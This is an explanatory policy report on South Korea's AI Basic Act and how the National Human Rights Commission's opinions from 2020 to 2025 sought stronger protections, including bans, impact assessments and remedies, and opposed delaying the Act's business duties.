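# South Korea's National Human Rights Commission and the AI Basic Act

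## The Commission, the ministry and the AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines state support for the AI industry with a fairly short set of duties for businesses that supply AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), whose job includes promoting that industry, steered the bill and now administers the law. The National Human Rights Commission of Korea (NHRCK), which can only advise, has argued both before and after the Act passed that the law gives people too little protection.

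### The Commission's powers

The Commission operates under a statute of 24 May 2001, whose purpose clause refers to human dignity and safeguarding democracy in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *National Human Rights Commission of Korea Act* (2020). It has eleven members, of whom the National Assembly nominates four, the President four and the Chief Justice three. Article 19, which UNHCR reproduces in English, lists the Commission's tasks. Besides investigating rights violations and discrimination, the Commission studies laws, expressly including bills before the National Assembly, and presents recommendations or opinions on them, so commenting on AI bills was part of its ordinary work. It may also submit legal opinions to courts and the Constitutional Court in cases involving human rights, under Article 28 in the Asia Pacific Forum translation.

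Article 25 of the *National Human Rights Commission of Korea Act*, in the Asia Pacific Forum's text, requires the head of an agency who receives a recommendation to respect it, try to implement it, and send the Commission an implementation plan within 90 days. It sets no such duties for opinions. The Commission issued its statements on the AI bills and the Act as opinions, although several English accounts call them recommendations. A recommendation would have required the ministry to respond in writing, but would not have forced a change in the law.

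The Commission's own standing is in some dispute. In its 2026 work plan, it acknowledges outside concern about its independence. Members discussed the plan on 12 January 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Human Rights Commission to Address Early Morning Delivery* (2026). Concern about appointments is older. GANHRI, the global alliance of national human rights institutions, observed in its *SCA recommendation for National Human Rights Commission of Korea* (2021) that the Commission's rules set no single formal selection process for the three nominating institutions to follow.

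### From a failed bill to a statute

The government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019, and MSIT gave the drafting to one of its agencies. Much of what follows comes from two accounts that have opposite sympathies but agree on most of the events. Park, who wrote *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), is a Seoul National University law professor who advised against copying the EU's approach, sits on the presidential AI council and receives research funding from MSIT. Chang, Lee and colleagues wrote *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (2025) for digital rights groups that campaigned for a stricter law.

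Members of the 21st National Assembly (2020 to 2024) introduced between eleven and thirteen AI bills, depending on the count. On 14 February 2023, a subcommittee of the science and ICT committee approved a merged version with an "allow first, regulate later" clause, under which companies could launch AI products freely and face restrictions only afterwards. Civil society groups objected, and the Commission asked for the clause to be removed. MSIT had offered to drop it by the time the bill lapsed at the end of the Assembly's term in May 2024.

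The 22nd Assembly started again and moved faster. Members introduced 21 bills, and the committee merged 19 of them, according to Yang's *Significance, Contents, and Limitations of the Korean Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of those 19, five came from the then ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides together, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's briefing *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The committee held one public hearing, on 24 September, and finished the merged text on 26 November after two subcommittee meetings. It also renamed "high-risk AI" as "high-impact AI", a term from a Canadian bill that later expired. A week after the committee finished, civil society groups filed a complete alternative draft as a petition.

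That was 3 December 2024, the day President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Three days later the AI bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, whose chairman proposed passing it first and amending any unfinished parts later. The full Assembly approved it on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions (*New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared*, 2025). The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and businesses then had a year to prepare (Choi, *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*).

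According to Park, MSIT wanted to promote AI but put duties in the law as well because it cared most about speed, and a bill that combined promotion and regulation gave each camp something. Park reports that officials informally implied that promotion was the main aim and that regulation was included to win support from activists and progressive lawmakers. In Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights*, however, a member of the activists' coalition says the ministry's process excluded them. "Excluded" seems too strong, since they submitted papers, MSIT answered at least one of them, and the final text includes several things they wanted, such as a definition of affected persons. But it leaves out the provisions they cared about most, bans and remedies.

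### What the state funds and builds

Under Article 1, the Act is meant both to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) summarised the law in three parts on the day it passed: a national system for promoting AI, support for the industry, and a foundation of trust for high-impact and generative AI, which is the only part mainly about protection.

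Article 6 obliges the minister to produce an AI master plan every three years. Article 7 sets up a council under the President to decide major policy, and Article 12 provides for an AI Safety Institute. Chapter III, the promotion chapter, runs from Article 13 to Article 26 and covers:

- research and development, technical standards and training data (Articles 13 to 15);
- help for smaller firms and start-ups (Articles 17 and 18);
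- recruitment of specialists and expansion abroad (Articles 21 and 22);
- regional clusters, test facilities and data centres (Articles 23 to 25).

Much of this only permits the government to spend money. In the summary by Chang and colleagues, the government "may" support research and "may" promote clusters, while the state's firm duty under the Act is to plan.

*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korean lawmakers often say 80 to 90 per cent of the Act is about promotion. A count of articles roughly supports this, since six of the 46 articles in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's current official translation (2026) put duties on businesses (Articles 31 to 36).

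The Assembly has amended the Act twice, on 1 October 2025 and 20 January 2026. The amendments added three articles, all in the promotion chapter. Article 17-2 covers the cost of using AI products and services, and Articles 22-2 and 22-3 cover research institutes. No article was added on business duties. Article 7 originally created a National Artificial Intelligence Committee, as translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025), and now creates a Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

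### Operators, users and affected persons

The duties apply to the "AI business operator". Article 2 divides operators into those that develop AI and provide it to others, and those that use a developer's AI to provide their own products or services. Public bodies can also be operators. A "user" is someone who receives an AI product or service. An "affected person" is someone whose life or rights are affected by an AI system's output, whether or not they use the system.

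These definitions determine whom the Act protects. Park gives the example of a developer that builds hiring software, a start-up that resells it, a company that screens applicants with it, and an applicant. Under the EU AI Act, the hiring company is a "deployer" with duties towards the applicant. Under MSIT's guideline of January 2026, the same company is a user, so the developer and the reseller owe their duties to it, and the applicant is only an affected person. Park thinks this misreads the statute, because a business that operates "by use of" someone else's AI describes the hiring company much better than the reseller. The guideline does not bind courts, so a judge could adopt Park's reading.

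Article 3, which sets out the Act's basic principles, does mention affected persons. If AI significantly affects someone's life, safety or basic rights, that person should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the reasons for a result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. They can also file reports and complaints. Chang and colleagues welcome both provisions but point out that the Act sets out no remedies for either.

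"High-impact AI" has a two-part test in Article 2. The system must be capable of seriously affecting life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and someone must be using it in one of the areas on a statutory list. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates that list in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Five areas are chiefly about safety: energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities and transport. Another five are closer to rights:

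- the provision of health care;
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest;
- judgments with a major effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions;
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for a service;
- the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school.

The eleventh entry on the list lets the government add areas by presidential decree. MSIT said in January 2026 that few existing uses qualify apart from highly automated self-driving cars, largely because its guideline excludes most systems in which a person makes the final decision.

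### The duties, article by article

Article 31 sets transparency duties for operators. They must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI, and must label the output of generative AI. Realistic synthetic sound, images and video need a notice that users can clearly recognise, with some latitude for artistic work. These duties apply only to operators, so a private person who makes a deepfake with someone else's tool is outside the Act, and Park observes that such people make most deepfakes. Lee gives the example of Grok, the xAI model that in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Act would have required a label on those pictures but given the people in them no other protection. Victims have to rely on South Korea's law against sexual violence, which punishes making such images for distribution.

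Article 32 covers AI systems whose training computation reaches a threshold, which the Enforcement Decree sets at 10^26 operations. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and report the results to the minister. No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote in early 2026, so for now the article is aimed at a few American developers.

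Article 33 leaves the first judgment to the business. Before supplying a system, the operator reviews whether it counts as high-impact, and may ask the minister to confirm. If it does count, Article 34 requires the operator to:

- make and run a risk management plan;
- explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as is technically feasible;
- run a plan for protecting users;
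- put people in charge of oversight;
- keep documents that show it has done all this.

The presidential council can add measures. Under Article 34, operators "shall implement" the list, which makes it binding, but the minister can only recommend that they follow the ministry's more detailed version.

Under the softer wording of Article 35, an operator offering a product or service that uses high-impact AI "shall endeavor to assess" its impact on people's fundamental rights in advance. Yang classifies this as an "effort provision" (노력 규정). An operator has arguably complied if it tries and gives up, and it faces no corrective order or fine even if it never tries. The article's only practical incentive is that state bodies must give priority in procurement to products that have been assessed. Article 35 matters because, according to Park, the impact assessment is the only one of the business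 duties that protects affected persons rather than users.

Article 36 requires foreign operators above certain thresholds to appoint a representative in South Korea.

### Exclusions, investigations and fines

Article 4(2) exempts AI for national defence or national security from the Act, leaving a presidential decree to specify which systems. According to Chang and colleagues, the National Intelligence Service requested the clause. In the Legislation and Judiciary Committee's debate on 17 December 2024, the lawmaker Lee Geon-tae complained that this one clause seemed to remove half of what the law covered, and asked how anyone could exempt a system that endangers life or basic rights merely by invoking security. An MSIT official answered that the EU AI Act also excludes security. It does, and a commentary from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, draws the same parallel, but the comparison does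 not really answer Lee's objection to the breadth of the wording. Chang and colleagues add that nobody knows when the separate legislation the government has in mind for these systems will arrive.

Article 40 lets the minister demand documents, send officials to investigate, and order an operator to stop or correct a violation. Article 43 caps administrative fines at 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. A business that neglects its high-impact duties under Article 34 is fined only if it then ignores a corrective order. MSIT has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

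Lee compares the Korean Act's maximum fine of 30 million won with the EU Act's 35 million euros and calls for higher penalties. The comparison is a little unfair, since the EU maximum applies only to breaches of its outright bans, and the Korean Act has no such bans. Even so, 30 million won is trivial for any large company.

### No list of prohibited uses

The EU Act sorts AI into four levels of risk and prohibits systems at the highest level, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). Its Article 5 bans, among other things, social scoring, AI that manipulates people into harming themselves, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools. These bans have applied since February 2025, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues,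 2026). The Korean Act has no equivalent. An operator that sold an emotion-recognition system to schools would at most have to follow the rules for high-impact AI, and Chang and colleagues are not sure that those rules cover emotion recognition. During the drafting, the government rejected a list of bans, saying that only the EU had one and that bans could hold back the industry.

The two laws differ in a similar way on impact assessment. Article 27 of the EU Act requires certain deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These are mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Korea's Article 35 covers more kinds of business, but they only have to make an effort to carry out an assessment. MSIT interprets this duty as applying to developers and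 resellers, who may never meet the people affected. Park complains that these businesses will have to base their assessments on guesses about how customers might use a product.

The text of the EU's Act is stricter, and its bans and rules for general-purpose models applied before the Korean Act took effect. The EU is still phasing its Act in, and according to Park, South Korea was the first to bring such a law fully into force. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a later regulation, 2026/1744, revised the timetable for several of the EU's high-risk obligations.

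## The Commission's opinions before the Act, 2020 to 2024

The Commission first commented on an AI bill on 2 April 2020, more than four years before the Act passed. It asked for two sentences stating principles and one more item in a government plan. By July 2023 it was asking for regulation of AI systems before release, orders to suspend them, and remedies for the people they harm.

### The 2020 opinion on an industry bill

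Kim Kyung-jin, then an independent lawmaker, introduced a bill to promote the AI industry on 21 November 2019. Under the bill, national and local government would support AI development and the science minister would draw up a promotion plan. The Commission addressed its opinion to the chair of the National Assembly's science and ICT committee, and printed the full text in *정보인권 결정례집 2002~2020* (2020), a collection of its decisions on information rights. The Commission agreed that the industry needed a law, but objected that Kim's bill contained nothing about human rights.

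The Commission was worried about discrimination, surveillance, faked images and decisions that nobody can explain. On discrimination, it cited Amazon's experimental CV screener, which learned from mostly male applicants and marked women down, and COMPAS, an American sentencing tool that it said rated Black defendants up to 77 per cent more likely than others to commit violent crime. On faked images, it relied on press reports that 96 per cent of deepfake videos were pornographic and that Korean women entertainers made up a quarter of the victims. It held that an unexplained decision matters when it affects someone's life, even if an unexplained move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, may not matter much. Some Korean companies and universities were already using AI interviews to choose staff and students.

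The Commission then reviewed eight sets of AI principles and reports, including those of the EU, the OECD and Australia's human rights commission. It found four common themes: human dignity, non-discrimination, transparency with accountability, and privacy. The article it drafted for Kim's bill used only the first two, requiring national and local government and AI businesses to protect basic rights and dignity, and to prevent discrimination and bias at every stage from development to use. To give the principles some practical effect, the Commission also wanted the minister's plan to cover human rights.

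The Commission anticipated the objection that such principles don't belong in a promotion law. It answered that international standards put most weight on the design and development of AI, the stages that an industry law deals with. It also pointed out that other Korean laws of this type, such as the one promoting the content industry, open with a statement of basic principles.

These requests were mild. The draft article had no penalty and no complaints procedure. The Commission did not ask for impact assessments, bans, or a duty to explain decisions, even though it had named opacity as one of the main dangers. The opinion had no direct effect because Kim's bill lapsed at the end of the 20th Assembly, as Park Cheol-eung reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*.

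### The 2022 guidelines

The Commission then wrote its own AI guidelines. Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, traces them to the chatbot Lee Luda in an interview published as *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* ("The rights of the affected person") (Kim, 2026). The start-up Scatter Lab launched Luda in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It drew about 750,000 users in two weeks, but the company withdrew it within a month over hate speech and misuse of private chat messages. Chang's institute complained to the Commission, which dismissed the case because Luda was not a human being. The institute kept pressing for a position on AI, and the Commission commissioned research that led to the guidelines. Chang is a campaigner describing her own influence, but the dismissal shows that a procedure for complaints against people and institutions was poorly suited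 to a chatbot.

The Commission announced the guidelines on 17 May 2022. They cover dignity and autonomy, transparency and explanation, self-determination, and non-discrimination, according to Cho's *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines... Recommends Government Compliance*. They also cover human rights impact assessment and the grading of AI by risk, which the 2020 opinion did not. The Commission said it issued the guidelines because people affected by AI had no chance to give their views or take part when institutions introduced and ran it.

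In 2020 the Commission had written only to a parliamentary committee about one bill. This time it issued a recommendation, the form that obliges agencies to reply. It asked the Prime Minister to coordinate ministries and to change the law to match the guidelines. It asked the science minister and the heads of the regulators for personal data, communications, competition and finance to do the same in their own fields, and to supervise both public institutions and private companies.

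### A moratorium on facial recognition

On 25 January 2023, the Commission asked the Speaker of the National Assembly and the Prime Minister for legislation on facial recognition. It also urged the Prime Minister to halt the use of real-time remote facial recognition in public institutions and public places until such a law existed. The Commission argued that a state that can collect facial data without control can track particular people, and that people who suspect this may stay away from lawful protests. It wanted exceptions only where the public interest requires them. It also wanted an independent body with human rights expertise to assess the technology's impact before anyone developed or used it, as Cho reported in *Human Rights Commission* (2023).

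The government replied in April and October 2023. It said that no government agency had introduced facial recognition in public places and that none would unless a specific law provided a legal basis. The Asia Business Daily's *Human Rights Commission* (2024) reports that the Commission's standing committee decided on 8 February 2024 that this amounted to acceptance.

The commitment was a success, but it required little of the government, which said it was not using anything it gave up. It is also much narrower than a ban in an AI law. It covers one technology and does not apply to private companies. It rests on a promise by the executive and would end as soon as the Assembly authorised a particular system.

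### The 2023 opinion and "allow first, regulate later"

The Commission gave its opinion on the merged AI bill in July 2023, five months after the subcommittee approved it. Besides asking for the removal of the "allow first, regulate later" clause, it wanted:

- a longer list of high-risk areas;
- regulation before a product's release;
- orders to suspend a system;
- remedies for people harmed;
- human rights impact assessments.

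These requests apply at different stages of a system's development and use. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The list of high-risk areas determines whether special rules apply to the software. Regulation before release and an impact assessment could catch a bias against older applicants before anyone is rejected because of it. If the bias appears later, a suspension order stops the software from rejecting more people during an investigation, and a remedy helps those it has already rejected. Under "allow first, regulate later", protection starts only at the later stages, after the software has been tested on real applicants.

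That rule works well for many products, such as translation apps, because users notice when the product is bad and stop using it. It works much less well when the person harmed did not choose the product and cannot see what it did. A rejected applicant usually does not know that software ranked her, let alone that it ranked everyone over fifty lower.

Luda is a useful test of later enforcement because the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection authority, investigated it after launch. According to Chang, when the authority asked the developer how many children under 14 were in its training data, the company answered that it did not know and kept no such records. The authority still fined the company in April 2021, so later enforcement had some use. But a regulator that investigates after launch depends on records that the developer had no reason to keep unless the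 law required them from the start.

Chang also points out that a victim who sues for damages has to prove that the system caused the harm, which is very difficult when companies keep its workings secret or cannot explain them. In her view, this is why human rights standards moved towards prevention, and towards the idea of an "affected person" who has rights before any harm occurs.

MSIT, on the other side, argued that AI was at an early stage and needed as little regulation as possible. Four civil society groups answered this in October 2024 in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, a paper on the AI bills then before the new Assembly. They were the digital information committee of Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers; the Institute for Digital Rights; Jinbonet; and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They pointed to an industrial robot that crushed a worker to death in November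 2023 after mistaking him for a box, and to KB Kookmin Bank, which they said dismissed 240 call-centre staff after introducing an AI service. The robot is the stronger example, because checks before release might well have prevented the death, while no bill then under discussion would have stopped a bank from replacing staff with software that worked.

Industry's other argument is that transparency reduces performance. Chang recalls a Google representative saying, at a conference Seoul National University organised in 2019, that anyone who wanted an accurate cancer diagnosis tool had to give up transparency. Some such trade-off may exist for particular models, but this is a weak argument against checks before release, because a hospital can measure how often a tool misses tumours without understanding how it finds them.

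The clause lapsed with the merged bill in May 2024, but by October the idea was back in two of the eleven bills in the groups' paper, Kim Sung-won's (Article 11) and Kim Woo-young's (Article 14). Its inclusion in Kim Woo-young's bill is a little surprising, because the groups thought that bill had the best definitions. It alone clearly separated those who provide AI from those who operate it in their own work.

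### The impact assessment tool

In 2024 the Commission issued an opinion asking MSIT to apply the Commission's human rights impact assessment tool. The Commission already had some experience with such assessments. During Moon Jae-in's presidency (2017 to 2022) it had persuaded the government to include human rights management in the yearly evaluation of public institutions, and state-owned companies began carrying out human rights assessments although no law required them to. Chang says her institute, having seen European attempts to assess AI in this way, suggested that the Commission extend its practice to AI.

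Benefit fraud detection shows what such an assessment involves. Korean welfare authorities use fraud detection systems, and APC (2025), a report on AI in South Korea, lists them among the uses that need proper rules and safeguards. A detector might give every claimant a fraud score and send the highest scorers to an investigator. Any human rights assessment has to determine, among other things, whether the system treats some groups worse than others.

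The assessor has to compare how often the detector flags honest claimants in each group, which overall accuracy does not show. If the detector flags 20 of 1,000 honest claimants in one district and 80 of 1,000 in another, an honest person in the second district is four times as likely to face an investigation. The training data may cause this difference. If investigators used to concentrate on the second district, they will have found more fraud there, and a model trained on their files will associate living there with fraud. The Commission described this mechanism in 2020, when it warned that AI learns the prejudices already in its data.

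The assessor then has to say what should change. The authority could add cases from random checks to the training data, remove the address from the model, or require an official to look at the file before anyone loses a payment. Removing the address may not help much if other data, such as the type of housing, reveal it, so someone has to measure the two rates again. If the gap remains, the authority has to justify it or stop using the detector.

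Claimants also need a way to challenge a score. Chang describes a case where this was missing. Someone asked a public institution why its AI hiring software had rejected an applicant, and the institution replied only that the supplier's system had given the applicant a B. A welfare office could give the same answer about a fraud score. An assessment before purchase could require the supplier to provide reasons that the office can pass on.

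According to Chang, European research finds that assessments work when affected people take part in them and the organisation has to respond to the findings. For the fraud detector, that means asking benefit claimants as well as the supplier's engineers. Chang also complains that MSIT has kept the budget and staff for impact assessment to itself, given the work to its own agencies and shut the Commission out. She accepts that the ministry is good at security and technical safety, but thinks an assessment of human rights needs the state's human rights body. The ministry's engineers could calculate the two rates above, but engineering can't settle whether a fourfold difference is acceptable.

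### The demand for prohibited uses

None of this amounts to a list of AI uses that the law should ban outright. The Commission did not ask for one in its 2020 opinion, though it mentioned that the European Commission was considering a ban of up to five years on facial recognition in public places. The 2022 guidelines, as Cho summarises them, call for grading AI by risk, which may or may not lead to bans. The 2023 moratorium comes closest, but it was meant to last only until the Assembly passed a law.

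On 31 October 2024, the four civil society groups clearly called for a statutory list of prohibited AI. Of the eleven bills they examined, only Kwon Chil-seung's had an article on prohibited AI. They objected that it left the types of banned AI to a later decree but put broad exceptions in the statute itself. They wanted the law to name the bans and to make each exception no wider than its particular ban required. As examples, they gave the EU's bans on social scoring and on building face databases from images scraped off the internet, as the American company Clearview AI does.

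They also argued on economic grounds that a company that has already built a product will fight a ban on it, and that a government wastes companies' investment by letting them develop what it will later forbid. This argument is persuasive for uses that are almost certain to be banned eventually. It is weaker for other uses, because a legislature that bans early may also ban some that would have proved useful.

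The groups followed the Commission on several other points. They cited it in support of compulsory impact assessments, at least for businesses that use high-risk AI, and of explicit rights and remedies for people harmed. Only Hwang Hee's bill gave users rights to an explanation, to object or refuse, and to obtain relevant documents, and the groups were unsure whether its "users" included someone whose welfare claim an AI system had judged. They also wanted penalties, since none of the bills punished businesses for neglecting their high-risk duties. MSIT replied that penalties needed social consensus first. The groups wanted an independent regulator too, but every bill was written on the assumption that MSIT would be in charge.

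### Who changed the bill

The final Act has no "allow first, regulate later" clause, which the Commission had asked to have removed. It includes impact assessment only as a duty to make an effort, which is weaker than the Commission had requested. This overlap alone does not show that the Commission caused either change.

Chang credits civil society with both changes. By her account, campaigners only just managed to get the clause removed, and their human rights impact assessment was added under the shorter title "impact assessment". The groups likewise said in their October 2024 paper that the clause was dropped in the previous Assembly because civil society objected. Chang and the groups are participants describing their own success, and the Commission was objecting to the same clause at the time. Civil society and the Commission may both have helped, and so may MSIT's wish to get a law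 through quickly.

The origin of the Act's impact assessment article is easier to trace. Lee Hoon-ki's bill, one of the eleven, already had an article that required only an effort to assess impacts and left the details to a decree. A month before the committee finished its merged text, the groups welcomed that article but criticized this weakness. The Act's version has the same weakness, so it probably owes more to Lee's bill than to the requests of the Commission or the groups.

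## The 2025 opinion against suspending the Act's duties

Less than three months after the government promulgated the AI Basic Act, a group of lawmakers proposed delaying most of its duties on businesses until 2029. The Commission opposed their bill in an opinion it announced on 1 September 2025.

### The suspension bill

Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party and her co-sponsors introduced the bill on 17 April 2025. It would have delayed Articles 31 to 35 for three years from the Act's start in January 2026, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). Of the six articles that put duties on businesses, only Article 36 would have taken effect in January 2026, so a large foreign company would have had to appoint a Korean representative that year but would have had almost no other duties under the Act until 2029.

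Hwang's stated reason was that premature regulation might make the country miss a "golden opportunity" to become an AI power as global competition intensified. Her argument was slightly surprising because Shin & Kim list her among the sponsors of the 19 bills that the committee had merged into the Act.

In April the Democratic Party held the most seats in the Assembly but was in opposition. Its candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won the presidential election on 3 June, so by September the Commission was objecting to a bill from members of the governing party.

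### The case for promotion first

Industry had asked for a delay before Hwang's bill existed. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* describes a hearing on AI that the Assembly's science and ICT committee held on 25 February 2025. Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, wanted the promotion chapter to start on time and the regulatory part to phase in after a grace period of two to three years. He said South Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, and that starting with regulation could burden the whole industry. This is a reasonable worry, because the first companies under a new kind of law have to spend money working out what it means, and their competitors abroad can learn from the results without that expense.

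At the hearing, MSIT cited a March 2024 survey by a government institute that put South Korea 1.3 years behind the United States in AI technology, compared with 0.9 years for China, 1.0 for Europe and 1.5 for Japan. AI models go out of date quickly, so a country more than a year behind may not have long to catch up, and its companies have to spread the cost of compliance over smaller markets than the American leaders do. But the survey can't show that regulation widens the gap, since neither the Korean nor the EU law was in force when the institute carried it out. Jang Jun-young, a lawyer, also spoke of a "golden time" at the hearing, meaning the eleven months left before the Act took effect. He thought the country's future depended on how well it worked out the details in that time.

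The better argument was about vagueness. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University who heads the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Association, told the committee that the problem lay in uncertain concepts such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". Article 33 requires a company to classify its own system before supplying it, so an unclear definition costs money even if the product turns out to be exempt. The company can pay for legal advice, drop the feature, or ask the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allowed 30 days for an answer, with one possible extension of another 30.

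Park Seong-ho had two narrower objections. He wanted wider exemptions from the labelling duty, and he worried about Article 40, which lets officials visit a company and inspect its books after only a complaint, possibly a false one from a competitor. MSIT's later draft decree exempts AI from the notice and labelling rules if its use is obvious or purely internal, and lets officials decline to investigate a complaint made for an improper purpose. So the government could meet both objections, at least in part, without delaying the Act.

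### ITIF's objection to process duties

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, made a different criticism later in September. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar, praises much of the promotion chapter but criticizes the regulatory part for making companies produce paperwork without holding them accountable for results. A company could have a risk plan, an explanation plan and full documentation, and still sell a system that works badly.

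ITIF goes through the articles one by one:

- Labels under Article 31 are technically fragile and do little about the harms that worry legislators, such as disinformation and deepfakes. Kim and Omaar prefer voluntary standards for tracing where content came from, and specific rules for specific harms.
- The computing threshold in Article 32 is a poor guide to danger. The AI Safety Institute should instead test systems after release in high-impact areas and publish what it finds.
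- In place of the self-assessment and documentation in Articles 33 to 35, each ministry should set measurable results for AI in its own field, and the national standards institute should design the tests.

They also think that the Act defines an "AI system" so broadly that it could cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet.

ITIF's point about results is good, and acting on it could protect people better than the Act does. For hiring software, a ministry could set a maximum difference between the rates at which the software wrongly rejects qualified older and younger applicants. That would help an older applicant more than a risk management plan she never sees. But measuring those rates requires records of what the software did, and keeping records is one of the process duties ITIF wants to replace. The ministries would also need time to write their standards.

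None of this supports Hwang's bill, which would have suspended the process duties without replacing them. ITIF wanted the Assembly to rewrite these articles. The only timing change it requested was a transition period in which companies would receive warnings or guidance before fines.

### The Commission's opinion

The Commission sent its opinion to the Speaker of the National Assembly and asked for "careful consideration" of the bill, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). Korean public bodies often use this polite phrase when they oppose something, and the Commission's reasons leave little doubt that it opposed the bill. It said the provisions Hwang wanted to suspend were needed to make AI systems transparent, safe and reliable from planning through development to operation.

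The mention of planning matters most for the question of delay, because a developer chooses its training data and decides what to record long before it has any customers, as the Luda investigation had shown. Duties postponed until AI was in wider use would come too late to affect those decisions for systems built in the meantime. If a company designed hiring software in 2026 without these duties, the software might have assessed thousands of applicants by 2029, with no record of how the company had checked it for bias.

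This request was also more modest than the Commission's earlier ones. In 2023 it had wanted suspension orders, remedies and compulsory impact assessments. In 2025 it defended an Act that had weak versions of some of these and lacked others, because suspending the Act's duties would have left even less in place for three years.

### What a delay would have saved companies

The Act's duties probably don't require very much of most Korean companies. Hardly any of them come under Article 32 or, on MSIT's reading, Article 34, and Article 35 carries no fine. That leaves the notices and labels under Article 31, and having to decide under Article 33 whether a system is high-impact.

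The questions companies have asked since the Act took effect are consistent with this. The reporter Jo Byeo-ri (2026) writes in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that MSIT's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026. Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI, together 71 per cent. A company may mark AI output with data that only a machine can read, but it must then also tell people at least once in text or speech. Companies complain that this removes most of the point of an invisible mark.

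Choi's warning about vagueness has therefore held up well. Jo quotes Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, who says people can still reasonably disagree about what "significant impact" means and wants a binding rule to settle it. It is much less clear that a delay would have helped. Although MSIT had published detailed guidelines, companies were still confused eight months after the Act took effect, largely over cases that arise when applying the rules to real products. Under a suspension, fewer companies would have had a reason to ask about them. A three-year delay might have given the Assembly time to improve the definition, but Hwang's proposal, as MLex describes it, was only to move the date.

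Supporters of a delay can now cite the EU, which has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI, including hiring and credit-scoring systems, to December 2027, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook notes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026). This weakens any claim that postponing such duties is irresponsible in itself. However, the EU let its transparency duties start on schedule in August 2026. Hwang's bill would have suspended all five articles, including the transparency duties, until January 2029, about a year after the EU's new date for high-risk AI.

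### What people would have lost, and what they would have kept

People subject to automated decisions already had some protection under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which has applied since 15 March 2024. It covers decisions that a fully automated system, including an AI system, makes by processing personal data. The law firm Hwawoo explains the provision in *「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준」 행정예고* (2024), a briefing on the data protection authority's draft standards.

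If the decision significantly affects a person's rights or duties, she can refuse it. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or have a human process the case again, and tell her the result. She can also ask for a concise and meaningful explanation, or for a review, which may require the organisation to correct or add to her data and run the process again. The organisation can turn her down if it has a legitimate reason, after weighing her interests against its own and those of others. An organisation that violates these rights can be fined up to 30 million won, the same maximum as in the AI Basic Act.

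Suppose an employer uses software that scores job applicants and automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off. A rejected applicant could use Article 37-2 against the employer whether or not the Assembly suspended the AI Basic Act. In one respect, this protects her better than the suspended articles would have, because MSIT interprets the duties in those articles as owed to the employer, not to her.

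Now suppose a recruiter reads all 400 files with the scores beside them and makes the decisions. Article 37-2 no longer applies, because the draft standards exclude decisions in which an authorised person plays a real and meaningful part. MSIT's guideline would probably keep this software out of the high-impact category for much the same reason. The applicant has little protection under either law, so she would have lost little if the Act's duties had been suspended.

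A recruiter who approves whatever ranking the software produces falls between these cases. Lee Keun-woo, another lawyer at Hwawoo, argues in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026) that a person's nominal approval is unlikely to take such a system out of the high-impact category. The draft standards' requirement of meaningful involvement supports a similar conclusion under Article 37-2.

Suspending the duties would mainly have removed protections that prevent harm. Article 37-2 helps an individual after a decision has been made about her, if she knows that a machine made it. She would not learn from an explanation of her own rejection, for example, that the software rejects people over fifty twice as often as others. Article 34 at least requires the developer to plan for such risks, put someone in charge of oversight and keep documents, which the draft decree sets at five years. People would also have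 lost the labels on realistic synthetic images and sound, which Article 37-2 does not cover.

The Commission had the better argument on the whole, though the Act offers less than the Commission implied. Industry was right that the definitions were unclear, but clarifying them would have addressed the problem more directly than a three-year delay.

### The bill stalls and the fines wait

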